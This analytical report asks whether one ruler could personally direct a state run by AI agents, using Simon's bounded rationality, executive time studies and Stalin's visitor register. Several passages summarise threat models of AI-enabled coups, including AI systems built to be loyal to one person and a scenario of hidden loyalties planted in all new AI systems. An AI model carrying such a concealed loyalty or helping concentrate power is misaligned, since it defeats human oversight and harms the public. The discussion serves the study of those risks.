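# Span of control and control loss: can one ruler direct a state run by AI systems?

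## Why rulers have had to delegate, and what AI is said to change

Delegation means letting other people make decisions while keeping final authority over those decisions. Every ruler has had to delegate, partly because one person can attend to only a few matters at a time. Two terms from the study of armies, public administration and firms describe the consequences of this limit. Span of control is the number of subordinates one superior directs without an intermediary. Control loss is the part of a superior's intent that fails to reach or bind those who do the work. In the mid-2020s, writers on AI policy asked whether AI agents (AI systems that pursue a task over many steps with little human input) could replace soldiers and officials and free a ruler from needing other people at all.

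In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could free rulers from depending on other people. Even dictators need soldiers to use force, civil servants to govern and a broad workforce to produce economic output, and this spreads power through society. In their view, sufficiently advanced AI would make it feasible to replace all these people with systems loyal to one person. Someone who seized power with human help could then replace the helpers too, including the closest allies, and act entirely as he or she wished. The argument concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategic planning and public administration, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar do not expect such systems to be slavishly loyal by default, but they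 worry that a determined head of state could get them built that way, especially in a crisis.

Hadshar (2025), in *Extreme power concentration*, an article for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that running Amazon takes 1.5 million. Hadshar argues that with AI workforces, undertakings of that size would no longer require large human teams, or require persuading those teams that the undertaking is acceptable.

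As of late 2026, AI agents often complete software jobs that would take a skilled professional a day or longer, and developers run them one at a time or in large teams. Methods for monitoring the agents remain imperfect.

### Refusal and attention

Rulers have depended on other people in two ways, and AI could remove one while leaving the other. In one, rulers need people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. Forethought calls human reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders a crucial check on power throughout history, and most of the published dispute is about this check. Lian (2026) also addresses it in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, replying that AI lets autocrats see far more, but they still rely on coercion, and the henchmen who carry it out can shirk, defect or disobey.

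Rulers have also had to delegate because one person cannot attend to everything, and this would be true even if nobody ever refused an order. If a ruler spent twelve hours a day directing a million perfectly obedient AI workers, each worker would get about four hundredths of a second of attention a day. Forethought's report estimates that if AI systems match the human brain's computing efficiency by 2030, AI companies could afford to run millions or billions of copies around the clock, and each might do a month's or even a year's worth of thinking in a day. In a fictional scenario that Hadshar uses as an illustration, a council with nine seats directs hundreds of millions of AI workers, or more than twenty million per seat. The council manages this by having AI systems draft most of the proposals and evaluate the options.

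Loyalty affects the demands on a ruler's attention only indirectly, because a ruler who trusts subordinates can check them less. Even perfectly obedient subordinates still need someone to give them orders.

In this report, the ruler is one person who holds final authority and wants to direct the state personally. Economists would call the ruler the principal, meaning the person on whose behalf others act. A subordinate is any person or AI system that carries out the ruler's orders. Economists use the word "agent" for this, but it could be confused with AI agents. A lieutenant is a trusted human subordinate who decides matters in the ruler's name. A layer is one level in the chain of command. The attention bottleneck is the limit on how many matters one person has the time and concentration to decide or check.

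Control loss also differs from "loss of control", the AI-safety term for AI escaping human direction. For example, if a ruler orders every ministry to cut spending, a perfectly loyal ministry might cut fuel for the border guards because fuel is the easiest item to cut. This is control loss, even though the ministry still obeys the ruler and would reverse the cut if the ruler heard about it and objected.

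### Bounded rationality

Herbert Simon, the American social scientist who won the 1978 Nobel prize in economics, gave the standard account of why attention runs short. His term "bounded rationality" means that people make choices with limited knowledge, time and ability to compute.

Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) describes the usual economic model, in which a rational person picks the action with the highest expected value. An action's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. To choose this way, the person must know every outcome in advance, attach a value to each, and rank them all consistently. Simon saw no evidence that people can or do perform these computations in situations of any complexity.

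The replacement takes much less effort. The chooser sets a threshold, the aspiration level, that divides satisfactory outcomes from unsatisfactory ones, then looks through some of the available actions and takes the first whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory. Simon later named this satisficing. A person selling a house might decide that $15,000 is acceptable and take the first offer that reaches it, without estimating what next month's buyers would pay. When someone has several goals that are hard to compare, each goal gets its own minimum. Simon's example is a choice between jobs that differ in salary, climate and prestige. The thresholds rise when the chooser finds good options easily and fall when good options prove scarce.

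Chess shows how much searching a decision-maker can avoid by accepting a good-enough option. Simon estimated that a sequence of sixteen moves from the middle of a game, eight by each player, allows about 10<sup>24</sup> legal variations. Checking them all at a billion a second would take more than thirty million years. By looking for a clearly winning position and testing only the replies that might spoil it, he cut the lines examined to fewer than 100 in each of two trial positions. An AI system can search far more widely than a person, but it also has to stop somewhere, so somebody has to decide what counts as good enough.

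### Organizations as a way of coping

Even a ruler who settled for good-enough decisions could not run a government alone. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) listed two further ways to make an impossible decision manageable. One is to replace a broad goal with tangible subgoals whose achievement somebody can observe. The other is to divide the decision among specialists and coordinate them through communication and authority. Simon concluded that the elaborate organizations of modern production and government make sense only as machinery for coping with the limits of human comprehension. On this view, a ruler needs ministries because one person cannot comprehend enough to govern alone, and people's willingness to obey has little to do with it.

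Internet names are a small example of this division, used in MIT teaching notes that discuss Simon's ideas on hierarchy. No central office could name every computer. Instead, whoever controls "edu" hands out names within it, the holder of "mit" does the same one level down, and someone in one building can call a machine "ginger", certain that the full name is unique. The people at the top never hear about that machine and don't need to.

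According to the same notes, a second benefit of hierarchy is stability, which Simon illustrated with a parable about two watchmakers. Both build watches of a thousand parts, and an unfinished assembly falls apart whenever they are interrupted. Tempus builds each watch in one go, while Hora builds stable units of ten parts and then joins the units in tens, so Hora loses very little at each interruption. Simon calculated that Hora would be about 4,000 times as productive. The notes report that the computer scientist Nancy Lynch objected to the calculation, though the answer is off by only a factor of two. With a one-in-a-hundred chance of interruption at each part, Tempus needs about 2.3 million steps per watch and Hora about 1,170, so the ratio is roughly 2,000, half Simon's figure.

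Government departments divide less cleanly than computer names, and here delegation starts to cause problems for the ruler. In 1934–35 Simon studied public playgrounds in Milwaukee, which the school board and the city's public works department ran together. Simon recalled that the heads of the two agencies appeared to agree on the programme's purpose and did not seem to be competing for territory, yet they quarrelled constantly over how to split the money between maintenance and play supervision. The public works administrator saw a playground as a green oasis in a crowded city, while the recreation administrator saw it as a place where children played under adult guidance. Neither could calculate what an extra dollar would achieve in maintenance or supervision, so each judged by the nearest goal that could be observed.

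Simon called this subgoal identification, and later found it among business executives who had all read the same case study. Those from sales and accounting thought the company had a sales problem, while those from manufacturing saw a problem of internal organization. Nobody in either example was disloyal, so replacing these people with loyal machines would not obviously have helped. Whether AI agents pick up subgoals in the same way is a question for experiment and observation.

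In Simon's theory of employment, an employer hires a secretary without knowing which letters will need typing, and the secretary does not much mind which they are. Simon called the range of orders an employee will accept the "zone of acceptance". Within it, the employer can wait to choose until the need is clear. An AI subordinate that accepts any order has, in effect, an unlimited zone of acceptance. This removes the problem of refusal, but someone must still decide which orders to give.

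### Attention where information is plentiful

In 1971 Simon turned from computing power to attention in an essay called *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World*. Its best-known line is that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention" (reprinted in context in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload*, 2015). Information uses up the attention of whoever receives it, so most of the burden falls on the reader. Caulfield's *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971* (2018) retells one of the essay's examples. A foreign office's teletypes fell behind with incoming dispatches at eventful times, so it replaced them with much faster printers. Apparently no one asked whether the people who read the dispatches, including the foreign minister, could keep up with the larger volume.

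The essay also contains a test that applies to AI almost unchanged. Conversable Economist quotes Simon as saying that a computer or a new office reduces the demand on everyone else's attention only if it "listens and thinks more than it speaks", meaning that it absorbs more of the information they used to receive than it produces. By this test, an AI system that reads ten thousand field reports and sends up one page saves the ruler attention, while one that writes ten thousand new proposals for approval takes up more of it, however good the proposals are.

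Karl Deutsch, a political scientist on the same 1971 panel, thought that Simon had made attention too simple. In Caulfield's summary, Deutsch broke it into a cycle of recognizing that something deserves notice, keeping track of it, interpreting it, choosing a response, carrying the response out, and learning from the result. This correction is useful here because a ruler can delegate any one of these steps and keep the rest. Rulers have always left most of the carrying out to others, but delegating recognition is riskier because a ruler cannot respond to something that nobody has brought up.

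### The sceptical argument

Put together, these ideas give a reason to doubt that AI would let one person direct a state:

1. Directing a matter takes some of the ruler's attention, if only to learn that the matter exists and to pick a course.
2. The ruler's attention is fixed. AI adds no hours to the day.
3. AI multiplies what has to be directed, because it makes workers cheap, numerous and fast.
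4. So a growing share of matters gets no attention from the ruler, and someone or something else decides them in the ruler's place.

No single author seems to have made this argument in full. Simon makes the first two steps, writing about managers and officials. The third draws on estimates of enormous AI workforces from Forethought and Hadshar, who are on the other side of the dispute and use those estimates as part of their case that one person could hold enormous power.

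If a ruler works *T* hours a day, each matter takes *t* hours, and the state generates *N* matters a day, the share that the ruler can decide in person is at most *T*/(*t* × *N*). To use invented figures, a ruler who works ten hours a day and spends six minutes on each matter can decide 100 matters a day. If the state generates 10,000 a day, that is 1 percent. If AI raises the number to a million, the share falls to 0.01 percent, and the ruler would have to decide each matter in 3.6 seconds to get back to 1 percent.

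The third premise looks weaker than the first two. More activity does not always mean more decisions, and an AI system that passes Simon's test reduces the number that reach the ruler. One order can also settle any number of cases. In a scenario that Forethought invents, the head of a government AI project takes up an AI adviser's idea and orders the AI workforce to build a hidden loyalty into all new systems, which each generation passes on to the next. But that order is unusually easy to apply. Most orders meet cases that the person giving them did not foresee, and whoever applies them then has to use judgment. Forethought makes much the same point about what a well-behaved AI system should do, since laws, norms, instructions and morality often conflict and are all matters of degree, and a ruler's wishes may be no easier to write down.

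Older work on management suggests that management layers would survive a change of workforce. A contribution to *The Impact of Computers on Management*, looking back on a decade of experience with computers, makes what it calls a sweeping assertion that in the long run people build similar structures for similar tasks, which is why armies resemble one another more than they resemble universities. If the task shapes the structure, a ministry staffed by AI agents may need intermediate levels too.

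### The reply: AI deputies

Someone who thinks that AI removes the limit can accept all four steps and deny that they matter. They can grant that something else decides in the ruler's place, but argue that it can be an AI deputy that decides as the ruler would have. Human lieutenants constrained their rulers because they had ambitions and allies of their own, and because their time was limited too. An AI deputy could lack the ambitions and allies, and the ruler could run more copies if one didn't have enough time.

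The published reply is mostly implicit. Forethought comes close to stating it when it says that the leaders of a coup might never lose power, because AI systems could go on guarding and carrying out their aims long afterwards. Those systems would have to decide a great deal unsupervised. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* addresses processing limits more directly, though only for surveillance. It says that watching a population used to take many informants, police officers and analysts, and that AI can remove the limit set by how much information they could process. This is plausible, but it concerns the analysts' attention, and a ruler may still have to decide what to do about the people the system flags.

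The reply is strongest when the ruler's wishes are clear and the results are easy to see. It is weaker when the ruler has not yet formed a wish. Simon doubted that people have a complete set of preferences that anyone could consult, because aspiration levels shift with what turns out to be achievable, and a creature does not know how well it likes cheese until it has eaten some. A deputy facing a question that the ruler has never considered can either guess or ask, which takes up the ruler's limited time and attention. A good guess may be all that the ruler needs, but the ruler can find out whether it was good only by checking, which also takes time.

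## What chief executives and heads of government do with their hours

The share of matters a ruler can decide in person depends on how many hours a day the ruler has for making decisions. Even a long working day leaves fewer hours for this than one might expect, because people at the top spend most of their time with other people, and much of that time on something other than decisions. Researchers have measured in detail how company chief executives spend their time. Records for heads of government are much patchier, and records for dictators, such as Stalin's visitor register, are rare.

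### Chief executives

In 1967 and 1968 Henry Mintzberg, then a doctoral student at MIT, followed five American chief executives for a week each. They ran a consulting firm, a hospital, a school system, a consumer-goods manufacturer and a technology company. Earlier researchers had mostly asked managers to fill in diary forms, which showed where a manager was and with whom, but not what they talked about. Mintzberg argued in *Structured Observation as a Method to Study Managerial Work* (1970) that an observer could also record the purpose of each contact, and develop the categories while observing.

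The five chief executives Mintzberg observed worked 202 hours between them, or about 40 hours a week each, not counting travel to outside meetings. Scheduled meetings took 59 percent of this time, desk work 22 percent, unscheduled meetings 10 percent, telephone calls 6 percent and walks around the premises 3 percent. Mintzberg counted 547 activities. They averaged 22 minutes each, but about half lasted less than nine minutes and a tenth lasted more than an hour.

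The executives spent about 40 percent of their time talking to people on exchanging information, and 12 percent on ceremony. Strategy and negotiation, which Mintzberg classed as decision-making, took 21 percent of that time. That is roughly 33 of the 202 total hours, or six to seven hours a week for each executive.

Mintzberg studied only five executives, but *Mintzberg was Right!*, a replication with four top managers, supported his findings in all important respects. The length of a typical activity is less certain because it depends on who records it. Tengblad (2000), in *Continuity and change in managerial work*, studied eight Swedish chief executives over four weeks. They logged about eight activities a day when they kept the records themselves, but the count rose to 27 when Tengblad observed them. They worked almost 62 hours a week and spent a fifth of that time travelling. Tengblad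 (2006), in *Is there a 'New Managerial Work'?*, compared top executives with Mintzberg's five and found a much larger workload and less fragmented time, so constant interruption may not be a fixed feature of the job.

Michael Porter and Nitin Nohria of Harvard Business School tracked 27 chief executives for a study published in 2018. The executives' assistants coded their time in 15-minute blocks, day and night, for 13 weeks, according to Bloomberg Opinion's *CEOs have to go to lots of meetings* (2018). All 27 had attended a Harvard workshop that Porter and Nohria led, so the sample was not random. Their companies had average revenue of $13.1 billion, according to Fortune (2018). The executives worked 62.5 hours a week and spent 72 percent of that time in 37 meetings, which implies an average of about 73 minutes per meeting. Most of their time alone came in stretches of an hour or less,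 according to Associations Now's *CEOs time strapped not always time savvy* (2018). They spent 43 percent of their time on the agenda they had set for the quarter and about 36 percent reacting to events, according to Fortune's *CEOs should prioritize time management study says* (2018).

The largest of these studies, *CEO Behavior and Firm Performance* (Bandiera, Prat and colleagues, 2020), covers 1,114 chief executives of manufacturing firms in Brazil, France, Germany, India, the United Kingdom and the United States. For a week, interviewers telephoned each executive or the executive's assistant every morning to ask what the executive planned to do, and every evening to ask what had happened. Only 17 percent of the executives approached took part. Half the firms had 300 employees or fewer, so most of these executives ran something much smaller than a ministry. They worked 50 hours a week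 on average, and spent 70 percent of that time interacting with others and 30 percent on preparation and travel. They spent only 4 percent on what they called emergencies, so much of the "reacting" in Porter and Nohria's sample was probably fairly routine.

Bandiera and colleagues then used a machine-learning method to place each executive on a scale between two patterns of behaviour. "Managers", at one end, visited plants and met production staff and suppliers one at a time. "Leaders", at the other, spent their time with other senior executives and in meetings that brought several departments together. A firm whose chief executive was one standard deviation closer to the "leader" end had about 7 percent higher sales, given the same labour and capital. Firms that hired a leader improved gradually, and the difference appeared after about three years.

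This result seems to count against directing an organization personally, since the "leaders" worked mainly through their top subordinates. But Bandiera and colleagues caution against telling every executive to behave like a leader. Their model suggests that some firms do better with managers, and that the performance gap arises because there are more managers than firms that need them, leaving about 17 percent of firms with the wrong type. Still, the result suggests that close contact with operations often has a drawback for a chief executive, probably because it takes up hours also needed for coordination.

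### Presidents and prime ministers

The best records of a head of government's time are the White House logs known as the President's Daily Diary, which the National Archives assembles from notes by the Secret Service, switchboard operators and other staff. *The President's Work in 100 Days* (Sullivan, 2020) uses them to study the first hundred days of presidents from Eisenhower to George W. Bush. It puts the average working day from Lyndon Johnson onwards at 14½ hours, seven days a week, although the start and finish times in the same passage (about 8 a.m. and 9:30 p.m.) are only 13½ hours apart.

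Extending the day further gains little. Sullivan found that a temporary extension leads to twice as much down time over the next three days. Presidents who spend more time as commander-in-chief or chief diplomat have less personal time and spend less time managing the White House's own decision-making, which includes refereeing disputes between senior advisers. Outsiders find the load hard to predict. Before the 2000 election, interns working for George W. Bush's strategist Karl Rove studied earlier presidents' first hundred days and drew up a detailed plan that underestimated the demands by hundreds of percentage points. Sullivan still calls it the most accurate attempt of its kind.

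Scholars disagree to some extent about how much choice presidents have over their time. Sullivan sees so little variation between presidents that the duties seem to dictate the schedule. *Speaking, Thinking, and Being President* (Beckmann and Kaminski 2023), which codes records from Jimmy Carter's first day to the end of Ronald Reagan's first term, concludes that the use of time depends on who holds the office, because presidents differ in stamina, priorities and efficiency. Both could be right if new presidents all face much the same demands and develop their own habits later. A ruler with no legislature to answer to would presumably have more freedom than Carter or Reagan had.

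Outside these archives the evidence is thin, and politicians or their staff have often selected it. The logs become available only 12 years or more after a president leaves office. Roll Call's *Presidential office hours FDR to Trump* (2018) notes that Harry Truman's contain few entries for the hours after he left the office for the day. Public schedules are less reliable. According to The Conversation's *A brief history of presidential lethargy*, the historian Michael Schaller wrote that Reagan's staff released a false schedule showing long hours. Leaked private schedules from Donald Trump's first term left about 60 percent of his time unstructured, according to Business Insider, but they can't show what he did with that time.

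The appointment diaries of British prime ministers from 1979 to 1997 are a limited record and contain nothing about the meetings themselves, according to The National Archives' catalogue entry, *Prime Minister's Office*. The Institute for Government's *Becoming prime minister* (2026), a guide to the job, draws on interviews and civil-service briefings and covers how a new leader organizes time. New Zealand publishes ministers' diaries, but the ministers decide which meetings count as party, personal or constituency business and leave those out. One minister told the news site Scoop that his main work over the past month had been negotiating the budget for his party's Māori caucus, and that none of those meetings were listed.

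McCann (1997), in *A Day in the Life of a Chief Executive*, followed six heads of New Zealand government departments for a day each. They worked 11 hours on average and spent 64 percent of that time in meetings. McCann saw small choices, such as whom to invite to a meeting about a problem, add up to something like a policy. McCann saw no major decision in the six days, and nobody gave a direct order.

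### How many decisions fit in a year

A chief executive who works Porter and Nohria's 62.5-hour week for fifty weeks a year works 3,125 hours. Meetings, which include most ceremony, take 72 percent of that time. Travel takes perhaps another 8 percent, based on Mintzberg's executives, who spent 18 hours in transit on top of their 202 hours of work. That leaves roughly a fifth of the working year, or about 625 hours.

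Some decisions happen in meetings. If strategy and negotiation fill 21 percent of meeting time, the share Mintzberg found for conversation in general, they add about 470 hours. The table also includes a case in which the ruler never meets a subordinate, and an extreme case in which the ruler works a president's 13½-hour day, seven days a week, and only makes decisions.

| Time available for decisions | Hours a year | 5-minute decisions | 15-minute decisions | 60-minute decisions |
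|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside meetings and travel | 625 | 7,500 | 2,500 | 625 |
| The same, plus strategy and negotiation in meetings | 1,100 | 13,200 | 4,400 | 1,100 |
| Outside meetings and travel, plus all time now spent meeting subordinates | 2,200 | 26,400 | 8,800 | 2,200 |
| Every working hour of a president's week | 4,725 | 56,700 | 18,900 | 4,725 |

The inputs come from different samples and decades, so the numbers are only rough estimates. Using the Swedish executives' travel share of 21 percent, for example, would reduce the 625 hours to about 220. The first row also assumes that the ruler spends every free hour deciding and none reading the papers.

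Five minutes may be enough for a decision of state. Mintzberg saw an 18-minute meeting cover fifteen topics, and one executive got through 132 pieces of mail in less than four hours. Executives can work this fast only if they already know the background or trust whoever prepared the matter. In Mintzberg's composite example of a morning, an executive sets the price limit for a deal worth millions in one short phone call and signs a funding request from the head of research without reading it. Both would count as decisions in the table, although the head of research had really made the second one.

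### Which hours AI could free

All of these time studies predate AI agents, so the effect of AI on a ruler's hours has to be inferred. AI could most obviously save time on reading, drafting and briefing. Mintzberg's executives handled about 36 pieces of mail a day, which would take roughly an hour at the pace of the executive who processed 132 pieces. An AI system could do most of that work. According to Sullivan, presidents increasingly take advice through memoranda instead of formal group meetings, and an AI system could summarize those memoranda too.

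But the first row of the table assumes that somebody else does all the reading and drafting, so better summaries can't take the ruler past 625 hours. Going further means cutting meetings, where AI subordinates would have an advantage over human ones. Porter and Nohria's executives spent 70 percent of their meeting time with subordinates, partly to win their support. McCann's department heads spent 27 percent of the day leading and encouraging their staff, more than they spent on any other role. AI agents presumably need none of this. If they replaced every subordinate and the ruler stopped holding such meetings, about 1,575 hours would come free, which gives the third row.

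A total of 2,200 hours a year would be three and a half times the original figure. It is an upper limit, since the ruler would still need time to instruct and question the AI agents. At five minutes per decision, the ruler could make about 75 decisions a day. In the previous section's invented state, which generated 10,000 matters a day, the ruler's share would rise from about 0.2 percent to 0.75 percent. If AI also multiplied the number of matters by a hundred, the share would fall far below 0.2 percent. A ruler who cared about only a few hundred large questions a year might still find 2,200 hours ample, provided those questions were easy to pick out.

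Other hours look much harder to hand over. Sullivan found that presidents spend more time on diplomacy than on commanding the armed forces, even during hostilities, and a foreign leader or a powerful ally may not accept an AI system in the ruler's place. Porter and Nohria wrote that people treat face-to-face time as a sign of who matters, so sending a substitute could give offence. Public appearances have the same problem. An AI system can set out options and recommend one, but rulers who want a decision to be their own still have to think about it. Bill Clinton was so frustrated at finding no time to think that he ordered a formal study of how he spent his days.

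An autocrat could also free up some hours without AI. Hadley writes on the website Civil Service World that a British minister with a marginal seat far from London may be in the office only from Monday afternoon to Thursday lunchtime, and that parliamentary business takes up much of that time. A ruler who faced no elections could drop most of this constituency and parliamentary work.

Time that technology saves doesn't necessarily go to decisions, either. Tengblad compared a typical executive from the Swedish study with one from around 1950, and found that travel had grown from 3 to 23 percent of working time even though transport had become much faster. The later executive's company earned 95 percent of its revenue abroad, while the earlier executive could probably walk to many appointments in central Stockholm. In the White House, the number of public events on the president's schedule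 has doubled, but they take the same total time. Sullivan also found that the share of the day presidents give to communication has not changed since Eisenhower, despite changes in communications technology.

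## Rulers who tried to decide everything: Stalin and Mao

Chief executives and elected presidents share authority with boards, courts or legislatures. From about 1932 until his death in 1953, nobody could overrule Joseph Stalin, and he tried to decide a very wide range of matters himself. Russia opened many Soviet archives after 1991, so historians can now estimate how much of his time this took. Mao Zedong wanted similar control over the Chinese Communist Party's orders but took much less part in its routine work, and there are fewer records of how he spent his time.

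### Stalin's hours

Stalin's staff kept a register of who entered his Kremlin office and for how long. Wheatcroft (2004), in *From Team-Stalin to Degenerate Tyranny*, turned the entries for 1930 to 1953 into a database. Stalin met about 2,800 people there over roughly 10,800 hours. He had visitors on about 40 percent of days, for an average of a little over three hours on each. Most people came rarely, but Vyacheslav Molotov, who headed the Soviet government from 1930 to 1941, came 2,927 times and was present for about 76 percent of the hours. No other visitor was present for more than about a third.

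Wheatcroft also counted the decisions issued each year in the name of the Politburo, the committee of about ten party leaders at the top of the Soviet state. The last column below shows Stalin's office hours divided by that number.

| Year | Days with visitors | Office hours | Politburo decisions | Office minutes per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1934 | 140 | 501 | 3,945 | 7.6 |
| 1937 | 241 | 828 | 3,425 | 14.5 |
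| 1939 | 250 | 931 | 3,080 | 18.1 |
| 1942 | 231 | 1,009 | 1,211 | 50.0 |
| 1947 | 136 | 342 | 1,044 | 19.7 |
| 1949 | 111 | 227 | 2,401 | 5.7 |
| 1951 | 47 | 94 | 3,214 | 1.8 |
| 1952 | 37 | 73 | 1,785 | 2.5 |

The last column is only a rough measure, because Stalin also read drafts outside these meetings, sent instructions while on holiday, and used the meetings for much besides Politburo business. The 1942 figure is high mainly because a separate State Defence Committee had taken over most of the Politburo's work. Still, the change after the war is too large for these factors to explain. Between 1947 and 1951 the number of decisions tripled while Stalin's office hours fell by almost three quarters.

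From 1937 to 1944 Stalin took no summer holidays. After the war he was away for about three months or more in most years, and for 154 days in 1951. Wheatcroft found no sign that he made up for the absences by seeing visitors more often when he was in Moscow. Georgy Malenkov, Lavrenty Beria, Nikolai Bulganin and some of the older leaders increasingly ran things while he was away. According to Wheatcroft, Stalin came to resent depending on them and began to make erratic decisions. He was in his seventies by then and his health was failing, so age explains a good part of this. But the Soviet state could evidently issue 3,214 decisions a year in his party's name while taking up very little of his time.

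During the war Stalin gave more attention to the army and less to other business. Military leaders accounted for about 8 percent of participation in his meetings in 1935 and about 41 percent in 1944. The share of government leaders, who ran the economy, fell from 46 percent in 1939 to 27 percent in 1943.

*Allocation under Dictatorship*, a survey of archival research by Gregory and Harrison (2005), puts Stalin's workload much higher, at 1,700 hours in official meetings in 1934, or more than 200 eight-hour days. Wheatcroft's total for Stalin's office that year is 501 hours. Formal party meetings cannot account for the difference, because Stalin attended only 14 Politburo sessions in 1934 and no meetings of the party's two other standing committees. *Bergson's Basic Hypothesis and the Soviet Archives* (Gregory 2003) calls the same 1,700 hours "private meetings" and takes the figure from pages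 in a book by the historian Oleg Khlevniuk. According to Wheatcroft, those pages list the number and length of visits.

Adding up the visits person by person counts an hour with four visitors as four hours. Doing this with Wheatcroft's percentages for the eight most frequent visitors of 1934 gives about 1,720 hours. This is probably where the 1,700-hour figure comes from, though neither source confirms it. If so, 501 hours is the better estimate of Stalin's own time in office meetings, and 1,700 hours is his colleagues' combined time in them.

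Wheatcroft uses the register of Stalin's visitors as evidence that he was not a lone dictator. He argues that Stalin worked for most of his career like the head of an editorial team, and that his surviving colleagues exaggerated his isolation after 1953 to escape responsibility. Boris Bazhanov, one of Stalin's secretaries in the 1920s, remembered him waiting until everyone had spoken and then announcing the conclusion most of them had been moving towards. But Bazhanov left before Stalin had full power, and the register can't show who made the decisions. Gregory and Harrison conclude that from about 1932 Stalin got his way on every matter. The two accounts are compatible, because a ruler with the final word on everything still needs other people to prepare the questions.

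### What the Politburo decided

The Politburo met on 5 March 1932 with 69 people attending and 171 items on the agenda. If the meeting had lasted ten hours, each item would have had an average of three and a half minutes.

This was possible because the Politburo did little of its real work in such sessions. Wheatcroft describes them as a switching and recording mechanism. Every item had to arrive with a draft resolution, usually from a government agency. The Politburo could accept the draft, send it away for rewriting, drop it or postpone it. Small commissions did the rewriting, and much of the argument took place in Stalin's office. Over time the leaders came to approve most drafts by circulating them or in informal meetings instead. The Politburo made 1,446 of its 3,705 decisions in formal sessions in 1932, but only 309 of 3,945 in 1934 and 6 of 3,080 in 1939.

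The Politburo's total for 1934 works out at about eleven decisions a day. A ruler with 1,100 hours a year for decisions, the earlier estimate from studies of chief executives, could give each about a quarter of an hour. One person could therefore just about have considered all of them, if nothing else came up. But they were a small part of what the Soviet state had to decide, since it owned the factories and ran most of the trade between them. Gregory's *The Dictator's Orders* notes that the party's central staff was tiny. In January 1930 it had 375 people, many of them in the secret department and the chancellery. In the government's small planning office, one person and a secretary handled everything to do with cars and aircraft.

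### The dictator's curse

With so little time and so few staff, Stalin had good reason to let others decide small matters, and he often said he wanted them to. His subordinates still sent these decisions to him. Gregory and Harrison attribute this to what they call the dictator's curse.

Stalin could reverse any decision, and every official could reverse the decisions of the people below him. An official who settled a question alone therefore risked being reversed, and being blamed if things went badly. Passing the question up took almost no effort and shifted the blame to the official above, who faced the same choice and usually did the same. A minor question could rise through several layers until it reached someone who felt safe deciding it, and that could be Stalin himself, since only he had nobody above him. He couldn't readily tell which questions were minor without looking at them.

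Cars were scarce and everybody wanted them. The Politburo even decided matters like which factory would get three cars, and its members discussed whether a Soviet model should follow a Buick or a Ford design. Molotov had to settle quarrels between regional party bosses over who would receive an imported car. In his letters, Stalin discussed giving a Ford to one official, the depth of a canal, and whether a bridge should have one lane or two, sometimes in the same letters as orders to shoot people or change foreign policy.

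His deputies spent their days in much the same way. On 30 August 1931 Lazar Kaganovich, who ran party business when Stalin was away, attended a Politburo meeting on foreign trade, the transport of oil, the purchase of a tanker, and state buying of potatoes, vegetables, beef and chicken. The next day he dealt with a shortage of railway sleepers, arranged to move some tractors from agriculture to forestry if Stalin approved, and set up a group to draft a schedule of grain shipments for 34 regions. He then reported all this to Stalin. In almost every letter to Stalin, he set out some options and asked for Stalin's opinion.

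Work could stall when Stalin was away. In August 1931 the other leaders put off a decision on grain procurement until they had heard from him. In August 1932 Valerian Kuibyshev, the head of the state planning agency Gosplan, complained that the commission working on that year's plan had in effect fallen apart once Stalin and Molotov left. He asked for six weeks' leave and a different job.

Stalin disliked the workload too. On 13 September 1933 he refused to read some drafts about schools and told his colleagues, "The paperwork you are throwing at me is piling up to my chest." He wrote that they should decide for themselves, and soon. But in October he berated the Politburo for distributing tractors differently from the way he had proposed. Telling subordinates to use their own judgment has little effect if the ruler keeps correcting their decisions, because they will probably learn not to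 take the instruction literally.

The curse had limits, because officials did not pass everything up. Ministries sent Gosplan their figures late and with as little detail as possible, to prevent interference from Moscow. They sometimes gave Gosplan modest production targets while secretly setting harder ones for their own factories. In 1935 military shipbuilders ignored orders from the highest state authority because, they said, the orders interfered with military work. Gregory (2003) concludes that producers made most of the important choices about resources themselves. Officials sent up the questions that might get them into trouble and kept the ones that gave them control over materials and money. This seems to have served Stalin badly, since he could spend an afternoon on three cars while a ministry settled something far larger without him.

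Stalin's closest colleagues also learned to agree with one another before they came to see him. He complained that they knew he couldn't know everything and that "they want to make me a rubber stamp". He said he paid attention to disagreements and wanted to know how they had arisen, but his colleagues hid them. Looking for disagreements was a sensible way to use scarce time, because if two well-informed ministers disagree, the matter probably deserves a closer look, and if they agree, the ruler can often move on. When ministers settle their differences in advance, the ruler can no longer tell which matters need that closer look.

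Stalin praised Nikolai Voznesensky, a later head of Gosplan, for raising his objections openly. In December 1947 Stalin wanted to hold the next investment plan to 40 billion roubles. Voznesensky persuaded him to raise it to 50 billion, and Stalin eventually signed a plan for 55 billion. Voznesensky's colleagues later turned Stalin against him, and Voznesensky was shot. His death probably didn't make the other ministers more candid.

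### Why Stalin avoided general rules

General rules would have saved Stalin much of his attention. For example, if the Politburo had ordered that each region get trucks in proportion to the grain it had to move, that one decision could have replaced dozens of petitions every quarter. But the archives contain few stable rules. Ministries operated without charters. Planners started each year or quarter with new guidelines, and almost every plan is labeled "draft" or "preliminary" because anyone higher up could still change it. Researchers searching the ministries' archives have found only one final annual plan, for light industry in 1939.

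Gregory and Harrison attribute this to Stalin's unwillingness to bind himself. A regional boss who receives trucks as a favour has a reason to be grateful and to behave, which he would not have if a rule entitled him to them. Gregory (2003) writes that under such a system the rule becomes the dictator. The economist Friedrich Hayek had predicted in 1944 that the planners of an economy could not bind themselves to formal rules, because they would constantly face questions that general principles could not answer.

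Hayek's argument is a better excuse for Stalin than love of power. Early in 1933, after the Politburo had approved the distribution of vehicles for the quarter, the party committee in Kazakhstan reported that it lacked transport for emergency grain supplies. The Politburo tripled Kazakhstan's allocation of trucks. It also changed the plan to reserve 90 percent of cars for the bodies that supervised farming. These two interventions made the original plan useless, but a rule written in advance would probably not have allowed for the emergency in Kazakhstan.

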